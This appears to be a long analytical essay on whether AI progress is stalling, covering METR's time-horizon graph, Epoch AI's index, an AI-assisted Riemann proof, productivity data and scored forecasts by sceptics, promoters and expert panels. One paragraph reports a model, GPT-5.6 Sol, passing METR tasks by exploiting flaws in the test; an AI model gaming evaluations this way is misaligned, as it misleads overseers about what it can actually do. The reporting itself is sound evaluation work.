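Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the programming tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, drawn largely from its researchers' own peers. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work, and has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used. The human times are also a weak point for long tasks, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thinks take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

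The results also depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. According to METR (2026), the error in its estimates has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. The test is also running out of hard tasks, and METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works for METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

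*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means the early part of the graph exaggerates progress. But the finding gives little support to predictions of a stall, because the horizon kept doubling quickly after the doublings became harder.

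These objections are good reasons not to quote a model's horizon to the nearest hour or treat small differences between models as real, but they don't show that the trend is an illusion. Even comparing the top of METR's range for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (6.9 minutes) with the bottom of its range for Mythos Preview (8.5 hours) gives a 74-fold increase in three years, far more than errors of a factor of two or three could produce. Luu also thinks that AI has obviously improved since 2023, so his low opinion of the benchmark doesn't support Zitron's case.

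Cheating is a more serious problem for the newest models. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes passed tasks by exploiting flaws in the test. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these estimates. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of models' successes from an earlier round. Automatic tests can therefore make progress look faster than it is.

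In November METR published a new set of measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at programming.

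### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks on a single scale so that its comparisons don't depend on one test. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. The method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability passes difficulty. A benchmark on which every leading model scores near the maximum then has little influence on how they compare, which removes much of the problem with MMLU.

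The index broadly agrees with METR's graph. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's estimate for the period since 2023. The rule was derived from models that METR had tested, however, which makes the agreement less impressive.

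The index's main weakness is that a point has no natural meaning. Nobody knows whether a rise from 140 to 150 is as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160, so a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on the scale. That applies to METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI), thezvi accepts the result but points out that it relies on models Anthropic has not released. He concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

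Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". It reports that Cotra also wanted far more concrete evidence. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's apparent speed-up came from catching up with its competitors.

In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

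This is the best evidence against the claim that AI progress is accelerating everywhere. It is also evidence against a stall, because it shows a steady rise. Six weeks later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains. He may have been talking about a later and faster period, or promoting his company.

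Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no AI, found that AI's hacking ability is growing faster, and has shortened its estimates of how long that ability takes to double. Hacking is only one skill, so this is weak evidence that AI progress as a whole is speeding up.

### Problems with no answer key to leak

Unsolved mathematical problems can show progress beyond a benchmark's maximum score. The strongest single piece of evidence against a stall is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, released on 20 November 2026. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also establishes a more general version, which concerns a family of related functions that mathematicians use to study how primes are distributed. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein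 confirmed both results with separate computer checks.

No model could have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had found one in the 167 years since Bernhard Riemann posed the problem. Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". That week, thezvi wrote that proofs were coming "fast and furious" and that Google had joined in. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he also reported that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

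Famous successes are a poor guide to everyday reliability. AI companies choose which results to announce and have little reason to publicise the problems their models failed to solve. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. But these results refute the claims that language models stopped gaining ability in 2023 or 2024 and that they can only repeat what people have written.

### Work that a program can't grade

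Epoch AI, whose index shows steady gains, also produced some of the best evidence for the sceptics. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make them unreliable as reviewers of each other.

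Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent on these tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index. An index built from benchmarks can therefore miss a difference that matters a lot to an employer. The test covered one organisation's work and one round of models, so it shows how far AI falls short of a good researcher but not whether the gap is closing.

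METR found a similar shortfall. Its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the longest published record of AI doing real work, estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks set by its researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring a training run to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a model to its users.

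Naam uses these records to argue that the famous graphs are misleading. He calculates that, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, AI was 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark trend implies tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, while someone who knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which presumably reflects how messy real work is.

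Naam also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than a straight extension of METR's graph would predict. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI could close it in under two years if its performance on real work improved at the benchmark's pace. If Naam is right, that performance is improving more slowly and the gap is widening. Neither he nor OpenAI found that improvement had stopped.

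Success rates are hard to compare over time because researchers may give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, speeding up a program for adapting an AI model. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Fable 5, from June. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but repeating it with each new model would be a good way to test whether AI progress is stalling.

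### Growth and productivity

Economic statistics have changed much less than benchmark scores. Jason Furman, an economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the stock-market boom. The figure is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, because most of the money goes on imports and GDP counts only what a country produces. Furman calls the signs that AI has raised productivity, output per hour of work, "debatable and not large".

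The GDP estimate measures what companies spend on AI, so it would have risen even if the models had stopped improving. The productivity finding is more useful, and it supports the sceptics' case because it shows that better models have not yet led to much more output across the economy. But models can improve before output rises, because companies have to find uses for them, check their work and reorganise jobs around them. One reader of Cal Newport's blog compared this to the shift from paper to digital systems, which brought benefits only after companies had redesigned their procedures.

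Newport's *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* gives an example of what held companies back. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that was supposed to handle everyday online tasks, spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website. Epoch AI similarly noted that people completed about 73 per cent of a set of simple computer tasks, which took them about two minutes each, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40 per cent. Both examples involve older models, but they explain why models that were excellent at programming took time to become useful in other work.

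### What is left of the stall argument

Zitron's claim in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier is false by every measure that covers the period, including the forecasting contest, which involves no programming. The more careful claim, that models were still improving but more slowly, fits the pre-training figures for 2022 to early 2026. It doesn't fit the time horizon or Epoch AI's index, which include the gains from reasoning and tools. The only evidence that progress has doubled in speed is one company's redacted data, so a sceptic can reasonably reject that claim while accepting that progress continues.

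The claim that AI improves mainly where a machine can check the answer has held up better. Epoch AI's own tasks, METR's evaluation-design test and Naam's figures all support it, but OpenAI's success rates and METR's ratings show improvement outside the benchmarks too. These tests don't refute Marcus's doubt that AI will improve fast enough to repay its investors, because none of them measures profit.

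A real stall in AI progress would now show up first in records of ordinary work. If OpenAI's agents still completed about 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2027, on tasks no harder than this year's, that would be far better evidence of a stall than another exam on which every model scores 90 per cent.

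## Forecasts scored: sceptics, promoters and expert panels

A forecast needs a date, a test and a stated confidence before anyone can score it. For example, "I am 70 per cent sure that OpenAI's agents will complete fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2027" has all three. Most famous predictions about AI, hopeful or gloomy, are closer to "AI progress will stall", which has none of them.

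In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee put a 75 per cent chance on five big technology companies spending more than $500 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. He put 80 per cent on OpenAI and Anthropic both reaching their revenue goals of $30 billion and $15 billion respectively. The newsletter explained that forecasts made with 90 per cent confidence should come true nine times out of ten, a standard statisticians call good calibration.

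### How the Brier score works

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A person's overall score is the average across all their forecasts, and lower is better.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
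| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Overconfidence worsens a forecaster's score under this rule. Suppose someone correctly believes an event has a 70 per cent chance. Saying so gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 99 per cent gives about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50 per cent to everything.

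Forecasters can improve their average Brier scores by answering easy questions. Ten forecasts made at 90 per cent confidence that all turn out wrong average 0.81, a very bad score. Adding ninety forecasts at 99.9 per cent that the sun will rise tomorrow lowers the average to 0.08, which looks excellent. A Brier score therefore means little without scores on the same questions from other people, or from a simple rule such as "nothing will change", for comparison.

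### Dan Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Luu began his review after seeing the r/accelerate list of Zitron's failures. Because the list might have been cherry-picked, he asked ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions without specifying right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread, which would generally have counted against Zitron. He also dropped predictions that couldn't be proved false, hadn't come due, or were almost certain to be true.

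Luu left out one of Zitron's correct forecasts, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise more money, because a company that is certain to lose money must do one or the other, so anyone could have made the forecast with 99.9 per cent confidence. That is a reasonable decision, since nobody should get credit for predicting a near-certainty.

Most of the remaining predictions failed. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two predictions from the table, the ones about Cursor and the bubble.

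| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | In 2025 its revenue rose 22 per cent and its operating profit 20 per cent |
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of the year was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini had 750 million |
| Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, would sell at a fire-sale price, and even $10 billion was implausible | It sold in 2026 for $60 billion |
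| The AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026" | In July 2026 Zitron was still predicting OpenAI's collapse |

Luu found Zitron's reasoning as poor as his results. Part of Zitron's evidence that Meta was dying was an outside tracking firm's estimate that Facebook's monthly users had fallen. Luu considers that kind of data very rough, and most other estimates, along with Meta's own figures for its products, were rising. Zitron's claims about Google also contradicted each other. He said that Google was so desperate for growth that it was pushing AI into everything, and also that it couldn't possibly reach its target for Gemini users. One of Luu's correspondents pointed out that Google could have reached any target by pushing AI into everything.

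Zitron also made arithmetic errors. In a spreadsheet, he estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion and suggested that something was wrong with the company's own figures. Lee found that the spreadsheet skipped the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. When these mistakes were corrected, the discrepancy disappeared.

Zitron's forecasts about the technology have fared no better than those about companies. In 2024, according to quotations collected by the Hacker News user simianwords, he saw no signs that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could do significantly more than it already did. Reasoning models came out later that year. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) links this forecast to his financial case. In March 2024 he quoted companies that admitted AI brought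 them no revenue, and argued that AI would have to get much better to be profitable and couldn't. By April 2026 AI had improved a great deal, and he was still predicting the bubble's end.

### How far to trust the review

Luu thinks Zitron's record would score very badly on any measure because Zitron expresses such extreme certainty. Luu would translate some of his phrases into 99.9999 per cent confidence. But Zitron gave no numbers, and people often exaggerate for effect. If he was really 75 per cent sure, each miss would score 0.56 instead of almost 1. That is still worse than guessing, so Luu's verdict holds, but any precise score would depend as much on the confidence levels Luu chose as on Zitron's predictions.

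The choice of predictions may also be skewed, because ChatGPT probably found the most quoted ones, and people tend to quote outrageous forecasts more than dull ones. Luu says his review almost certainly contains several errors, because reading many bad arguments in a row makes him careless. He thinks a proper review would need a team of people rating the predictions separately. He has already corrected one entry, after a reader showed him that a forecast he had applied to GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, though Zitron's wording was unclear.

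Zitron doesn't seem to have answered the review directly. In a mid-2026 interview with IT Brew, *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he called benchmarks "rigged" and said the models' abilities were basically the same as a year earlier, though they "might be better at coding". That would be a reasonable reply to someone who relied only on benchmarks, but it doesn't address the Gemini or Cursor figures, which have nothing to do with them.

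Some of Zitron's financial argument may yet prove right. Tsai quotes a Hacker News user who agrees with him that OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to earn enough to pay for their commitments, that managers push AI on staff without understanding it, and that building too many data centres could cause a financial crisis. None of these claims has a date. After setting a deadline for the bubble, Zitron wrote that it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time", and Luu noticed that he made fewer dated predictions afterwards. OpenAI's forecast, which Zitron thinks absurd, will be easier to score. According to TheStreet (2026), the company expects $2.4 billion of advertising revenue this year and $102 billion in 2030.

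### Gary Marcus's record

Gary Marcus's forecasts are a better test of scepticism because he publishes a list each year and later reviews it. At the end of 2025 he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for that year as correct. Among other results, he noted that human-level AI had not arrived, that GPT-5 had been underwhelming and still invented facts, that AI agents were unreliable and that few companies apart from Nvidia were making a profit from AI.

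If Marcus had given each of his seventeen predictions a 90 per cent chance, his Brier score would be about 0.06, which is very good. But he marked them himself, and several depend on words such as "underwhelming" and "reliable", which an enthusiast would have judged differently. Some were predictions that something would not happen within twelve months, and these usually come true. His forecast about human-level AI still deserves some credit, because prominent people were publicly predicting the opposite.

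His forecasts for 2026 come due at the end of December. They are a mixed set.

| Marcus's forecast for 2026 | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No human-level AI in 2026 or 2027 | Right so far |
| Home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Hard to score without a sales figure |
| Work on alternatives to pure language models will grow | Hard to score without a measure of growth |
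| People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Looks wrong or early, since investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion in 2026 |
| AI will be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time | Right, with AI companies funding rival campaign groups |
| Trump may eventually distance himself from AI | Impossible to prove wrong, and in September he was calling warnings about AI a hoax |

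Marcus qualified his forecast about the bubble by adding that valuations might rise before they fell, so a record valuation in 2026 doesn't strictly refute it. He also predicted that his predictions would be less accurate in 2026 than in 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas and might make real progress. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of progress that would make a sceptic's predictions less accurate, although it used the sort of hybrid system he favours.

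Marcus has also offered bets, which require both sides to agree on a test. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet, which Musk didn't take. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if it could, and Brundage would give $20,000 if it couldn't. The bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was at least 91 per cent, or if he valued the publicity.

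Marcus wrote a year later that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had done any. One task, turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, looks much easier now than it did then. Others involved writing prize-winning books and screenplays, and judges could disagree about those for years. The bet is a better record of what both men believed than anything either has written about the other side's hype, and it remains open.

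### Promoters and their deadlines

Elon Musk's forecasts of human-level AI fail by the same standard as Zitron's forecasts. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. It wasn't, and Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest that it still wasn't in November 2026. Early in 2026 Musk also forecast that AI would bypass code altogether by the end of the year, to which thezvi replied only "No" in *AI #156 Part 1*. With under four weeks of the year left, AI agents are writing more ordinary code than ever.

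Sam Altman's claims are harder to score because he words them more carefully. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, he compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. He was describing a product already on sale, so the claim took no forecasting skill and users could check it the same day. GPT-5 was very good at some academic problems but still invented facts, so the claim was exaggerated, mostly in the words "any subject".

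In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and change what companies produce. Newport called this a bold prediction and concluded that "none of that ended up happening". He also quoted executives who had been more definite. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, said ChatGPT would begin doing things in the real world in 2025, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

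Newport is right about Weil and Benioff. ChatGPT Agent, the product that was supposed to book hotels, got stuck on a drop-down menu. His case against Altman is weaker because Altman said "may", and someone who gives an event a 60 per cent chance gets a Brier score of only 0.36 when it fails to happen. Newport also treats programming agents as an achievement of earlier years, but Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025. One of his readers similarly wrote that the year of AI agents had turned out to be the year of coding agents. Altman's forecast was roughly right for software companies and wrong for nearly everybody else, a difference his wording made easy to overlook.

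In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. By September 2025 AI was plainly not writing 90 per cent of code in general. A year later it was writing more than that share at his own company, Anthropic, according to the company's filing for its share sale, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

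Anthropic may have passed 90 per cent of code written by AI some months before it published the number, so this happened up to a year later than Amodei forecast at Anthropic, and later by an unknown amount elsewhere. The share is also easier to raise than it sounds. Infobae reports that Anthropic's engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and much of that is presumably code that nobody would have written by hand. People were also still involved in most code changes at Google. Anyone who took Amodei to mean in 2025 that programmers would soon have nothing to do was badly misled, though less so than anyone who expected little change.

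In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen would have done pretty well. Amodei's code forecast fits that rule if it means Anthropic's code, but Musk's forecast doesn't fit yet.

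Todd had a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he had argued that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers had accused him of falling for the companies' hype. But he also scored himself, and found that the figures he had given for the end of 2026 underestimated the pace of progress.

### What forecasters said about benchmarks

Panels avoid many of these problems because everyone answers the same questions by the same date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores AI would achieve on four tests in each of the following years. The first results came in mid-2022.

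| Test | Forecast for mid-2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly underestimated AI progress in language and mathematics, were close on video, and were slightly too optimistic about how well models would resist inputs designed to fool them. So by 2022 there was already evidence that people don't consistently overrate or underrate AI.

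The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, was a larger test. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose answers are now known.

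| AI result | Chance that superforecasters gave it | Chance that specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If the Olympiad question is scored as a plain yes or no, the superforecasters get a Brier score of about 0.95 and the specialists about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four misses are related, however, because the same improvement in language models raised AI performance on all four questions. Forecasters who didn't foresee it were bound to be wrong several times.

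The same review found that forecasters had been too optimistic about green technology, and that specialists had missed by more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were more accurate in AI, where change was fast, and less accurate in climate technology, where it was slow. Their better AI forecasts may reflect enthusiasm for their subject as much as insight.

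Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small gaps between groups were not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt anyone, sceptic or enthusiast, who claims to know when a trend will break.

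People who did well on the 38 short-term questions were about as worried about catastrophe as people who did badly, so accuracy did not help the organisers judge whose views about extinction to trust, as they had hoped it would. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and AI specialists 9 per cent.

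### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a survey on AI alone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly rounds of questions to computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public, intended to record what each group believes and why. Some rounds bear on the arguments in this field, including one on AI's contribution to building better AI and the valuations of technology companies, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

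The panel has already produced one striking miss. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median was 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The other groups gave similar answers. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, fourteen months after the survey closed.

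The panellists' reasons are more informative than the median. Those who gave low figures often wrote that the problems needed deep new concepts and that current AI could only apply known techniques. One specialist thought it couldn't do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Others gave low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which they thought made a yes by 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. The low median therefore partly reflects the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. Those who gave high figures tended to cite Olympiad medals and the fact that machines can check proofs.

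Many also relied on a promoter, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and gave a timeline of "a year or year and a half". People later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Another company proved the Riemann hypothesis instead, about four months after his deadline. Hassabis was wrong about the details, but his forecast was a much better guide than the panel's median, as Todd's rule would suggest.

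Panellists have since raised their forecasts of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round from April and May 2026, which repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. The ten-level scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

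These changes are small, and three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, as one would expect if they had started out too low. Nobody can score these answers until 2040, and the panel's date for human-level AI can't be scored yet either. Under the panel's strict definition, a system must outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost, and more than half the panel must agree that it exists. Among experts who expected this to happen before 2100, the median date was 2050.

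The panel's results are also easy to summarise badly. In February 2026 the institute published a round asking when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers, and that the full report was more cautious than the summary. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead, but it also had evidence. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters still led on every part of the test.

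That lead didn't last long. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the institute judged that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the same test. The newsletter's writer, a forecaster himself, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete, and now says he was wrong about where they were heading. His view was reasonable at the time, because the professionals' lead over the AI team in the Metaculus contests more than doubled between late 2024 and the spring of 2025. A year later that lead had nearly vanished (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

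### Comparing the three groups

Sceptics, promoters and expert panels tend to go wrong on different questions. Zitron consistently underestimated AI capability, user numbers and company growth. Marcus was much more accurate about what AI still couldn't do reliably, but has been early or wrong about when investors would lose confidence. Promoters were too early in predicting when AI would do general work outside software and when it would reach human level. Panels underestimated AI progress on exams and mathematics. Todd found a similar pattern over the past 18 months, in which superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

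That order applies to forecasts of AI capability, which most of the questions were about. Fewer of the panels' forecasts about profits, productivity or jobs have reached their target dates, and the economy has changed much less than benchmark scores have. A group that underestimated Olympiad scores could therefore easily overestimate economic growth.

The existing lists of predictions can't be used to rank who forecasts best, because each was selected for a purpose. If a forecaster got 70 of 100 predictions right, an opponent could truthfully report ten misses out of ten, and an admirer could report ten hits out of ten. An opponent compiled the r/accelerate list, and Marcus compiled his own. Luu and Todd tried to be fair, but one relied on ChatGPT to choose the predictions and the other judged a period in which AI did unusually well. The sceptics would have scored better in early 2025, just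 after the disappointment over scaling.

Luu used a better method in his 2022 review of famous futurists. He took the names from Wikipedia's list instead of picking them himself, and kept only people whose predictions were old enough to check. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu found that about 7 per cent of those same predictions were right. The difference came entirely from how strictly the predictions were marked, so the marking needs an independent judge as much as the selection does.

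The tournament comes closest to a fair comparison, since its participants answered the same questions and gave probabilities. It found no significant difference between specialists and superforecasters, and neither Zitron nor Musk took part. Sceptics and promoters could settle a good deal by entering a similar contest. Twenty questions that resolve in 2027 would be enough to start, if an outsider wrote them and they covered benchmarks, ordinary office work and company profits equally. Each person would give a probability for each question, and their forecasts would be compared with those from the simple trend line.
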